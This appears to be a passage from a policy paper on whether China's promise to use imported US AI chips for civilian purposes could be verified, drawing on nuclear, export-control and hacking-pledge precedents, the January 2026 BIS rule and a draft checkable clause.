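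Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced a cut of half a million troops without waiting for a matching Western cut. An untrustworthy leader could have done the same as a trick, but the cut would have weakened his own military.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe a disagreement over whether signals can build trust between states. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even harmless states end up competing. Their opponents reply that harmless states should always be able to find a signal that gives up enough to be credible but not so much that sending it is reckless. In AI, opening one data centre to foreign engineers might be such a signal, though neither Washington nor Beijing has announced one.

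### Canada's reactor and India's bomb

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later known as CIRUS. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, Canada would pay the external costs of designing and building it, and India would provide the site and labour. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run, in return for a similar promise.

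A reactor of this type produces plutonium in its fuel, which a country can extract and use in a bomb. Suppliers normally try to prevent this with safeguards, the inspections and records that account for nuclear material. The safeguards on CIRUS were lax, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents. Canadian officials noticed a "blackout" in India's plutonium statistics around 1970. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau then warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

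The United States had also warned India in 1970 that it did not consider any nuclear explosive a peaceful use, whatever its purpose, as Schneider (1974) recalls in the State Department cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion*. In February 1972, State Department analysts predicted that India would claim such a use was peaceful. On 18 May 1974, India set off a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

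By its own interpretation, India had kept its promise. Schneider wrote on the day of the test that India did not accept the American interpretation, and found "no dissimulation" in Indian officials' public statements about their nuclear policy. But the Carnegie Endowment (2006) says that India "cheated on its commitments" and has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design.

Canada stopped all nuclear cooperation. But the Soviet Union supplied reactor fuel and equipment, which reduced the penalty, and CIRUS itself ran until 2010, according to another page of the National Security Archive.

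Tighter safeguards might have given Canada an earlier warning, and perhaps time to put pressure on India before the test, but they might not have changed India's decision. India announced the explosion itself, so it clearly was not relying on secrecy by then. American analysts had listed the likely loss of foreign assistance among India's reasons to hold back, but India went ahead anyway. In terms of the formula, India valued what it kept more than what it lost. Mazer (2016), in *The Evolution of Canadian Agreements for Co-Operation in Nuclear Weapons and Technology*, concludes that the test revealed "the inadequacy of moral suasion".

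### The machine tools at Nanchang

The best-documented Chinese case involves a company promise similar to the certificates that chip buyers sign today. In 1994 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas was closing an Ohio plant that had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. It sold the machine tools to CATIC, a Chinese state company that bought equipment for both the military and civil aviation. CATIC was to use them to make parts for a civilian airliner called the Trunkliner. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996), a review by the US Congress's auditors, reconstructs what followed.

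The seller had strong reasons to want the licences. It valued the tools at about $5 million, but the Trunkliner programme was reportedly worth about $1 billion, and CATIC had written that the purchase would have "a big influence" on the programme. Pentagon officials had doubts. The Defense Intelligence Agency calculated that the tools had more capacity than 40 Trunkliners required. The two companies were already discussing a cut to 20, and the factory meant to house the tools did not exist.

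The Commerce Department approved the sale in September 1994, a day after American diplomats obtained CATIC's written assurance of civilian use. The approval required CATIC to store the tools in one place until the new factory was ready, meters to record how long the machines ran, and McDonnell Douglas to inspect them every quarter. Some officials pointed out that the seller's staff could tell if a machine was making something other than Trunkliner parts, but not whether the parts were for a fighter or for another civilian product, and that the meters could not show what a machine had made.

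On 24 March 1995 McDonnell Douglas took an inventory and found six of the tools at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighters and cruise missiles as well as motorcycles. Nanchang had put up a building designed for one of them, a large press. The US embassy could not send anyone to look, because the Chinese government objected to American checks on goods after delivery.

The American response was slow and mild. Commerce took six weeks to suspend the licences for four machines that had not yet left the United States. Its enforcement office waited six months to open a formal investigation, and did so only after the Pentagon requested one. Headquarters then turned down a field office's proposal to cut CATIC off from all American exports, judging that the evidence did not meet the legal standard. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce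 Department Finds*, Commerce concluded that three Chinese companies had "knowingly violated" export rules.

Still, the outcome was better than in India. Commerce refused to let the tools stay at Nanchang, and by August 1996 all of them were at the Shanghai factory that assembled the airliner. GAO found that CATIC had moved them before anyone misused them. A senior Commerce official credited CATIC's written assurance with giving Washington the leverage to insist on the move. The assurance did not prevent the diversion, but it was useful once the seller's inventory exposed the breach. Without the inventory, the breach might have gone unnoticed.

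### The 1985 nuclear agreement with China

The closest precedent for a civilian-use promise between the US and Chinese governments is the July 1985 *Agreement Between the United States and China for Cooperation*. Article 5 bars each side from using nuclear material, facilities or components from the other for explosives or "for any military purpose". Both already had nuclear weapons, and an attached minute confirmed that each could run its weapons programme as before with material from elsewhere.

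The U.S.-China nuclear pact had weak verification terms. Under the pact, bilateral safeguards "are not required," and the two governments arrange visits and exchanges of information through diplomatic channels. Senator John Glenn objected to the lack of explicit safeguards. GAO largely shared his reservations but found nothing that would rule out approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China Nuclear Pact 'Vague, Unclear'*.

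Congress let the agreement through but barred exports until the president certified, among other things, that the visits and exchanges would be effective in ensuring peaceful use. No president certified this until Bill Clinton in January 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) attributes the delay to Chinese contacts with Pakistan's weapons programme and to the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. By 1998 the two sides had a memorandum providing for annual reactor visits. China had also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised in writing to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. That promise meant giving up a customer, the kind of sacrifice that Kydd's theory treats as informative.

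Washington held back the goods for almost 13 years, until it had some access and some evidence of changed conduct, so it did not really rely on an unchecked promise. It also limited what a breach could achieve. GAO noted in an earlier review that the agreement covered low-enriched uranium for power reactors, which is unsuitable for weapons, and excluded the most sensitive technology.

The Congressional Research Service thought in 2015 that China was unlikely to make weapons from American-supplied material. China already had an estimated 1.8 tonnes of military plutonium, and no country had used reactors of the type on sale to make plutonium for bombs. The analysts also expected little growth in China's arsenal, which one outside estimate then put at about 250 warheads. That forecast was wrong, and by 2024 the Pentagon counted more than 600. There is no public evidence that American material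 contributed, but the episode shows that a weak motive for cheating can grow stronger after the supplier has delivered.

Technology was harder to protect than fuel because visitors who count a reactor's fuel rods cannot see whether engineers elsewhere have copied its pumps. American officials worried that China's navy would copy the sealed pumps of a Westinghouse power reactor for use in submarines. In the successor to the 1985 agreement, which the Obama administration sent to Congress in 2015, both governments accepted more monitoring, including reviews of facility designs and exchanges of accounting records. In 2018 the US Energy Department tightened controls on nuclear exports to China, citing the risk of military diversion.

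### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991–92

The United States and the Soviet Union made much larger promises without inspectors. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992. The two militaries withdrew thousands of warheads over the next two years. By comparison, the first START treaty, which provided for inspections of long-range weapons, took nine years to negotiate.

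Neither side had much reason to cheat. Most of the weapons were for a land war in Germany that had become very unlikely, and the break-up of the Soviet Union threatened to leave warheads in several new and unstable states. Moscow wanted those warheads returned to Russia at least as much as Washington did. Bush also moved first, which gave Gorbachev something to match. But the withdrawals were a weaker signal of trustworthiness than their scale suggests, because each side was giving up weapons it no longer needed.

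Without inspections, Russia's compliance remained in doubt. Satellite images could show troops leaving a base, but not how many warheads were in a bunker or whether workers had dismantled them. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished the promised work, particularly for its ground forces. American estimates of Russia's remaining stock of such weapons still range from about 1,000 to 2,000, which is too wide a range to settle the dispute.

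### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In June 2015 the security company FireEye told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2015), which advises Congress, that the hackers it tracked faced "very little risk and relatively few costs". On 25 September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

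The two leaders set up no inspections, but private security firms were already watching the networks of possible victims. A year later, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story in Fortune, reported that breaches by groups based in China had fallen by 90% in two years. Security executives and government advisers said in the story that China appeared to be keeping its word.

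The 90% figure came from FireEye, which gave the pledge a smaller role in explaining the decline. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 successful intrusions by 72 suspected Chinese groups since early 2013, including 182 on networks in the United States. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Intrusions dropped further shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. They continued at a lower level after the pledge, and 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

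FireEye credited several causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security firms had been publicly exposing Chinese military hackers since 2013. The US Justice Department indicted five officers in May 2014, and the White House signalled before the 2015 summit that it was preparing sanctions. Exposure raised p, while the indictments and the threat of sanctions raised L. The pledge may have raised both slightly, or it may only have recorded a decision Beijing had already made.

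Even FireEye could not say how many of the later intrusions broke the pledge. Its figures depended on where it had customers. In one case, hackers took files from an American technology company on navigation software, which has both commercial and military uses. FireEye could not tell whether this was spying that the pledge allowed or theft that it banned without seeing how the hackers used the data. It also doubted that Beijing directed every group to the same degree, which matters because the pledge covered only what a government "knowingly" supports.

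The improvement did not last. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the pledge, and in December prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign for China's Ministry of State Security. The British government joined the criticism, citing a similar promise Xi had made in London.

### Two readings of the record

The table applies the formula to the five cases. Its entries are rough judgements, because nobody can measure how much a government wanted a bomb.

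| Promise | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection | Cost of exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS, 1956 | High | Low for the plutonium, certain for the test | Moderate, and Soviet help reduced it | Broken, though India disagreed |
| CATIC, 1994 | Moderate | High, because the seller took an inventory | Low | Broken, then largely put right |
| US-China nuclear agreement, 1985 | Low for fuel, higher for technology | Moderate | High while China wanted reactors | No public evidence of diverted material |
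| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991–92 | Low | Low once warheads were in storage | Moderate | Largely kept, with disputes over the rest |
| Hacking pledge, 2015 | High | Moderate | High at first | Fewer intrusions, then accusations of a breach |

A sceptic can point out that the promises were least reliable when governments had the most to gain by breaking them. India wanted a nuclear option more than it wanted Canadian help, and China's restraint in hacking lasted only a few years. The promises that held ruled out things the parties had little wish to do. On this reading, an unverified promise mostly describes what a government would have done anyway.

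The other reading gives more weight to what happened after a promise was broken. CATIC's signature helped Commerce get the machine tools out of a missile factory. In 2018, Western governments could accuse China of breaking its own word, which was a stronger complaint than spying because those governments also spy. A leader's pledge may also help government officials who already favour restraint, although none of these cases offers direct evidence of that.

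Both readings fit the evidence, because a promise can be a poor substitute for checking and still be worth having. Five cases are too few to show how often unchecked promises hold, and the record is biased because undetected cheating looks the same as compliance. Some apparent successes, including the Russian withdrawals, may therefore involve breaches that no outsider has found. The failures are more reliable evidence, since someone had to discover them.

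### Mistrust from the Chinese side

Chinese writers describe the same difficulty, with the United States as a possible cheat. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an analysis of an international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not. Jin argued that military AI is so secret that any rule would be extremely difficult to verify or enforce. Each country fears that its rivals will break their commitments while it keeps its own, which Jin called "a classic prisoner's dilemma".

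Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar who wants to build on the Lima statement, is more hopeful but also cautious. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) lists verification and "persistent deficits in strategic trust" among the obstacles to arms control talks. Sun recommends that the two governments deepen the principles they already share before they attempt substantive military talks or technical cooperation. Meanwhile, they could cooperate in areas such as disaster forecasting and public health, which might build trust.

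That order is politically realistic, but the trust it produces may not extend to military matters. By Kydd's reasoning, cooperation on weather models reveals little about how either side would behave when a military advantage is at stake, since even an untrustworthy government would gladly take part. The AI talks have also given neither side much of a record to judge. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the results of the first round "modest".

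China's reluctance to allow checks is ambiguous evidence. Its objection to American visits in 1995 suited CATIC, which had something to hide. But an honest government might also refuse, because inspectors can learn secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Washington should trust a promise somewhat less if China refuses checks, but should not treat the refusal as proof of bad faith.

### When trust alone is enough

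Suppose a state relies on a promise it cannot verify and cooperates with the other side. It receives a benefit B if the other side keeps the promise and suffers a harm H if the other side breaks it. The state gains on average when the probability of compliance is above H/(B + H). This threshold is 50% if the benefit and the harm are equal, and 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit.

Trust alone is therefore reasonable when the promising side has little to gain by cheating and the trusting side could withstand being wrong. It is also reasonable when a serious breach would be discovered in time and the cheater would lose more than the gains it could keep. Trust was reasonable for the 1991 withdrawals mainly because the motive to cheat was weak. CIRUS met nearly none of these conditions, and the supplier could have known most of that beforehand.

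A civilian-use promise about AI chips does poorly by most of these standards. China's motive to divert licensed chips may be fairly weak because its armed forces have other sources, just as they did for plutonium. But diversion is unusually easy because AI is dual-use and China's government, under its policy of military-civil fusion, encourages companies to share technology with the armed forces. Chips can also change users without being moved, unlike the machine tool that was taken to Nanchang.

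The main weakness of an unverified promise is that violations are hard to detect. If a cloud company rents 200 chips to a defence institute through a subsidiary, an outsider with no access to its records might have a 2% chance of finding out. Under the formula, the loss from being caught would then have to be 49 times as large as the gain. The main US penalty is to stop selling chips, and the Chinese government has been limiting purchases of those chips anyway. A company such as Tencent may fear the penalty more than the government does, but it may not feel free to refuse a request from the armed forces. Whoever trained a model on the chips would still have it after the sales stopped.

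Other AI promises need less checking. Neither Trump nor Xi appears to want a machine to decide to launch nuclear weapons, so the Lima statement on human control of that decision can rest largely on self-interest. That would change if the two governments extended the statement to early warning or conventional operations, where a commander in a crisis might badly want the speed that automation offers.

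For chips, even an unverified promise from Beijing would be better than company certificates, because American officials could hold the Chinese government to it, as they tried to do with the hacking pledge. But Washington should not approve a sale because of such a promise if the sale would otherwise be a mistake. The promise would also have to be more precise than India's, because "peaceful purposes" could be read to allow a nuclear explosion.

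## Wording a civilian-use promise so that it can be checked

A promise to use AI chips for "civilian purposes" leaves even more room for argument than India's promise of peaceful use, because an army and an insurance company can run the same software. Drafters can make the promise less ambiguous by defining it in terms of who uses the chips, what they use them for, or something an inspector can count.

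### Users, purposes and countable facts

Suppose the cloud company in Guizhou buys 10,000 H200s and promises that no military organisation will use them. Proving a breach requires a contract, invoice or account record that connects the chips to a military body. Such evidence is fairly clear once found, because the body is either on the agreed list or not. But the promise allows a civilian software firm to rent the chips for navy work, and it prohibits a military hospital from using them to schedule surgery.

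A promise about purpose comes closer to what the seller cares about. If the promise bans military use of the chips, the navy's contractor is in breach and the hospital probably is not. But a breach is hard to prove, because an inspector might watch a customer train a model to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs and still not know whether the customer will use it to plan parking or air strikes. FireEye had the same problem with the stolen navigation files, which could have served either a company or an air force. Proof of purpose usually comes from outside the data centre, for example from a military tender, a defector or the finished weapon.

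The company could instead promise that 10,000 chips with listed serial numbers will stay in one building, and that no customer will use more than 50 at a time. A missing chip, or a log showing a customer using more than 50, would then prove a breach, and inspectors who disagree on other matters should still get the same count. McDonnell Douglas could show that its machine tools had been diverted because the export approval specified where they had to be. But missile designers could still use the chips every day, 50 at a time, without breaking the promise.

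A drafter needs to include both terms that refer to countable facts and a rule about users or purposes. Countable facts can show that something is wrong, but only a rule about users or purposes makes it a military breach rather than a bookkeeping error.

### The "dead zone"

Such rules are harder to write for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difficulty to two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, whether the military and civilian versions share a development path, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

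When civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also highly integrated, they learn much that has nothing to do with the agreement. States can usually cope with one of these problems. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, but governments let inspectors in because a nuclear site reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Shipbuilding is widespread, but big guns and thick armour distinguish a battleship from a civilian ship, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspections.

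Vaynman and Volpe say technologies with both problems are in the "dead zone". Their main example is the failed attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures from inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

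Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. Arms control failed for nearly every technology in the dead zone, and the exception, the ban on biological weapons, has no inspectors. This is limited support for the theory, because only five of the cases are in the dead zone. One of the five is motor vehicles, for which the data set records no negotiations. Nobody seems to have wanted a treaty on motor vehicles, so it is hard to attribute the lack of one to inspection problems.

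They expect AI to end up in the dead zone too, because signs of military use would be hidden in source code and governments would not expose their algorithms to rivals. They are reasoning by analogy, since their data set includes neither AI nor components such as microprocessors.

### Civilian suppliers to both armed forces

Chinese military tenders suggest the first part of the forecast is right. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe an August 2025 request for a system built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The unit wanted it to translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. A news agency could use a system for most of these tasks. Other units wanted DeepSeek models to control groups of unmanned vehicles or to help with cyberattacks,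 so the same model may be used for both office work and military work.

The tenders also show how few chips military work can require. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, chips that need a US export licence, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for electromagnetic and infrared research. A limit written for data centres with hundreds of chips would not have covered that request.

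Chinese military tenders show that some units wanted American chips, although Jensen Huang argued, while he ran Nvidia, that China's military could not rely on them. The Wire China reports that military units and academies sought specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. The count comes from a study of more than 3,800 procurement records by the data company WireScreen. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) summarises the study. Buyers used intermediaries and shell firms, and American chips often appeared in the records disguised inside "domestic" Chinese servers. The requests do not prove that the chips were delivered, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot show how many American chips the military uses. Many of the tenders required domestic technology.

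The best evidence on integration comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The report draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looks closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, which together won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

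Some of the contract winners look thoroughly civilian. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of defence links rated "low risk", won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. The vast majority of the companies and research institutions were under no US sanctions, so a check against US sanctions lists would not have flagged them.

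The study covers only public notices, and some companies with no declared state owner probably have hidden ties to the state. Most of the biggest winners were state companies and defence institutes. The 2,090 contracts with a published price averaged only about $256,000, which suggests many modest projects rather than a wholesale merger of the two sectors. Even so, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, far too many to treat as a short list of known military users.

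The United States has much the same overlap. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which sell mainly to civilians. That December it opened an internal AI service, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as the first model. A Chinese state think tank had already praised American civil-military integration as a model for China in a 2018 article, which CSET has translated.

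AI as a whole therefore meets both conditions for the dead zone. For such technologies, Vaynman and Volpe advise regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, and accepting that a breach may become known only after the damage. That could suit a rule about launching weapons, but it suits a civilian-use promise less well because training a targeting model has no visible effect until someone uses the model.

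The history of missile talks suggests that a civilian-use promise would be easier to check if it covered a building that takes only civilian customers. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree a freeze on missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Within a few years the missiles had moved into silos while space rockets stayed on open pads, and the dual-use problem largely disappeared from the talks. The two sides did not separate their rockets to make inspection easier, but a data centre owner could separate civilian from military work for that purpose. A building with only civilian customers holds few military secrets, so its owner can show inspectors more of it. The owner would still have commercial secrets to protect, and a promise about one building covers much less than a promise about AI in general.

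### The January 2026 rule, clause by clause

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, contains the most detailed civilian-use wording now in force for AI chips. A company that wants case-by-case review of an H200 sale must make several certifications. BIS can verify some of them while the chips are still in the United States, but others concern what happens in China for years afterwards.

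| Clause | What BIS can settle before export | What needs evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second | Nearly all of it, through a laboratory test | Whether anyone has altered the chips |
| American supply: no delays for US customers, no diversion of factory capacity | Current orders and stock | Whether delays follow |
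| Volume: exports to China of no more than 50% of US shipments | The ratio on the day of application | Whether later exports keep to it |
| Non-military certification | Whether known parties are on a blacklist | Who uses the chips and for what |
| Know-your-customer (KYC) procedures | What the buyer has written down | Whether the buyer follows it |
| List of remote users | The names on the list | Whether anyone else has access |
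| Model weights | Only the buyer's undertaking | Where trained models go and who can use them |
| Physical security | The written description | Whether the building matches it |

The easiest limits to check are those on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. According to the makers' published figures, the H200 is well below both limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just below them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

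Before every shipment, an independent American laboratory with no stake in the sale must confirm the figures, and it must do the work in the United States. Chips made abroad must therefore enter the United States first, where they incur a 25% duty, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This lets the laboratory test them at a single point.

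The laboratory may test a representative sample of each batch, and the rule sets no sample size. If 1% of a large batch were faster than declared, a random sample of 50 chips would include at least one of them about 40% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time. Since a manufacturer has little reason to slip faster chips into a shipment, a small sample is probably enough.

This testing does not show whether a chip will be put to civilian use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the press release for the rule, described the tests as verifying "performance and security". The rule itself lists only technical specifications for the laboratory to confirm, and a chip that meets them works as well for a missile designer as for a hospital.

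The supply and volume clauses also serve a purpose other than ensuring civilian use: they protect American customers and keep sales to China in proportion to sales at home. BIS measures the 50% cap in total TPP, which for a single chip model is the same as counting chips. If exporters shipped all 879,868 approved chips, American customers would need to have received about 1.76 million of the same models. The cap rises with American sales, so it does not fix how much computing power China may have.

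The non-military certification contains the civilian-use promise. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, nor for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Blacklisted companies may not take part in the sale, and blacklisted or military users may not have remote access to the chips. The exporter signs the certification before the buyer has switched on any of the chips. The American seller bears the legal risk of a false statement, although the Chinese buyer has most of the facts.

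To address this gap, the remaining clauses require the buyer to describe how it screens customers and the exporter to give BIS a list of "intended" remote users in China and seven other countries. That list could be out of date a month after the application, and the January text sets no schedule for updating it.

The clause on model weights is the most ambitious. If the buyer rents out computing power, the buyer and its customers may not transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence unless BIS agrees. They also may not give a military user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. These limits matter because a military may want the finished model more than the hardware. But the clause does not cover a developer that trains models for itself and rents nothing out. It is also hard to reconcile with open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, which at least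 one Chinese military laboratory planned to run. The rule does not specify whether publishing weights counts as transferring them.

BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The rule does not give BIS a right to enter a Chinese data centre or see a customer's records, although BIS can attach further conditions to a licence. BIS therefore depends on the buyer's voluntary disclosures and on other sources for everything in the table's last column.

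### Who counts as military

The non-military certification takes its terms from older export regulations, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. A military end use means building an item into military equipment, or using it to support the development, production, operation or repair of such equipment. This definition fits AI less neatly than it fits aircraft parts, because an army can use a model to translate intercepted messages or write propaganda without any obvious connection to equipment.

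The definition of a military end user fills part of that gap. It covers the armed services, the national guard, the national police and government intelligence organisations, whatever they are doing. It also covers anyone whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses. BIS publishes a list of these users but warns that it is incomplete, so exporters have to judge unlisted buyers themselves.

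The term "military end user" is hard to apply to some institutions in the Chinese procurement data. East China Normal University, for example, won a contract for software for unmanned vehicles. If the vehicles are military equipment, the term could cover the whole university or only the laboratory that did the work, and perhaps only while the contract lasts. A broad reading would prevent hundreds of universities and companies from buying chips, while a narrow one would let the same laboratory rent them through another department.

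Section 1260H uses a different test. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) explains that a company qualifies if it does business in the United States and either has sufficient ties to the Chinese military or contributes to military-civil fusion. Affiliation with China's industry ministry can be enough to count as contributing to military-civil fusion, a category the National Law Review calls "expansive". The list therefore reflects a company's connections more than its use of any product. In June 2026 the Pentagon removed ten companies because they did not operate in the United States, so their removal does not show that they had cut their military ties.

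*Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD for indirect affiliation with the agency that oversees state-owned companies and for projects with the industry ministry. Neither reason shows that a company has supplied the armed forces. A listing is a "red flag", so an exporter must investigate whether the customer is a military end user before selling to it, and may find that it is not.

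The three tests can give different results for the same customer:

| Customer and work | Military end use? | Military end user? | Section 1260H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An army hospital scheduling operations | Probably not | Yes | No, it is not a company |
| A university laboratory writing control software for navy drones | Probably | Arguable | Unlikely |
| An online retailer with ministry research projects, recommending shoes | No | Not automatically | Possibly, if it operates in the United States |

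A bilateral agreement could not adopt any of these definitions unchanged. China would be unlikely to sign a text that let the Pentagon decide which Chinese companies were military, and a definition that depends on what someone "intended" invites the dispute that India and Canada had. If both governments instead agreed on a list of names and a procedure for adding to it, they would know whom the promise covered, although the list would leave out some real military users.

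### From a vague pledge to a checkable clause

Suppose the starting text is: "China will ensure that advanced AI chips imported from the United States are used only for civilian purposes." It does not say which chips, for how long, who is to report what, or what follows from a breach. A checkable version might read:

1. Scope: This clause covers every H200 or equivalent chip that arrives under a US licence, until its owner scraps it. Annex A lists each chip by serial number and building.
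2. Users and purposes: No organisation in Annex B may use these chips, either directly or through another company. Nobody may use them to design, test or operate weapons or to select targets.
3. Declarations: Every three months the operator reports to both governments where each chip is and which customers used more than 10,000 chip-hours, counting companies with the same owner as one customer. It reports any sale, move or loss within 14 days.
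4. Access: A joint team may visit each listed building four times a year with 72 hours' notice. It may count chips, read serial numbers and examine the contracts and usage records of ten customers of its choice. It may not copy customers' data or model weights.
5. Consequences: The operator has 30 days to explain a discrepancy. If it cannot, new shipments to it stop. If the joint team confirms a breach, the operator loses a deposit worth a fifth of the price of its chips and must close the customer's account.

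The numbers are only examples. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, so 10,000 in a quarter is about what five chips can do running continuously. The sixteen chips that the military laboratory wanted would pass that threshold in about 26 days. A defence institute that rented 200 chips for two days would use 9,600 chip-hours and would not be reported. A lower threshold would include it, but would also expose a larger number of ordinary customers. Counting companies with a common owner together makes it harder to split one large job among several shell firms, as long as someone can find out who owns them.

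The limits on access follow earlier treaties. Vaynman and Volpe describe how the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspections could take place, and how inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended after a set period. With 72 hours' notice, an operator has time to take a customer it wants to hide off the machines, but not to replace several hundred missing chips. The ban on copying weights protects the developers' main asset, but it also means the team has to infer a lot from contracts and logs.

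The deposit increases what the company loses if it is caught, even if Beijing would not mind the shipments ending. It would not deter a determined military, which could reimburse the company.

The ban on weapons work is still hard to verify from inside the building, but it is worth keeping because evidence may come from elsewhere. If a military tender named one of the declared customers, American officials could cite the ban and ask to see that customer's records. The ban does not cover smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips, or any model that a civilian customer trains honestly and later sells to the army. A rule on model weights like the one in the January regulation would formally cover such sales, but someone would still have to find out where the weights had gone.

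### What the United States would have to accept

Cai Cuihong has warned that China would reject a framework drawn up by the United States alone, which gives the United States a practical reason to accept reciprocal terms. Under the strictest version, it would list some of its own data centres as civilian and let a joint team examine their customers. Their operators would have to turn away the Pentagon or serve it from separate buildings. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, so this would mean sorting both machines and customers into civilian and military groups.

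The definitions would cause as much trouble as the visits. Applied to the United States, the BIS definition of a military end user would cover the Coast Guard, the National Guard and the CIA, and arguably the FBI. A Chinese copy of the Section 1260H list could include most of the leading American AI developers, since they work with the Pentagon openly. Under American law, as Kobes and colleagues explain, Pentagon contractors already need a waiver to use AI from companies on the US list in their contract work.

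American companies do not depend on Chinese AI chips, so Washington would ask why Chinese inspectors should visit data centres that contain nothing from China. Each government could more naturally accept checks on what its companies import from the other country. China would declare the H200s in Guizhou, and the United States would declare the dysprosium at the magnet factory in Ohio. The factory would report how much dysprosium it received and which customers bought the magnets, and a joint team could check the figures against its stock.

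That version is easier to defend, but it would raise the disclosure problem on the American side. A factory that supplied both carmakers and missile makers would have to keep separate stocks, and Chinese officials could learn from its records which defence companies depended on it. The Pentagon would probably object for much the same reasons that the Chinese military would object to visits in Guizhou. The two governments could begin with written declarations alone and allow visits only when the figures did not match. This would reveal less to each side but would also detect fewer violations.

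## Checking where the chips are

A quarterly declaration might list 75,000 H200s, the number BIS approved for Alibaba, in three data centres in Guizhou. An inspector needs to know whether those chips are there and whether the company has others elsewhere. Inspectors have several workable ways to check declared chips, but undeclared ones are much harder to find.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates six location checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. BIS or an independent auditor could carry out most of them, although BIS has no system for accrediting auditors yet. The table's effectiveness and intrusiveness ratings come from that paper. The costs are rough, except for the figures on signal delay.

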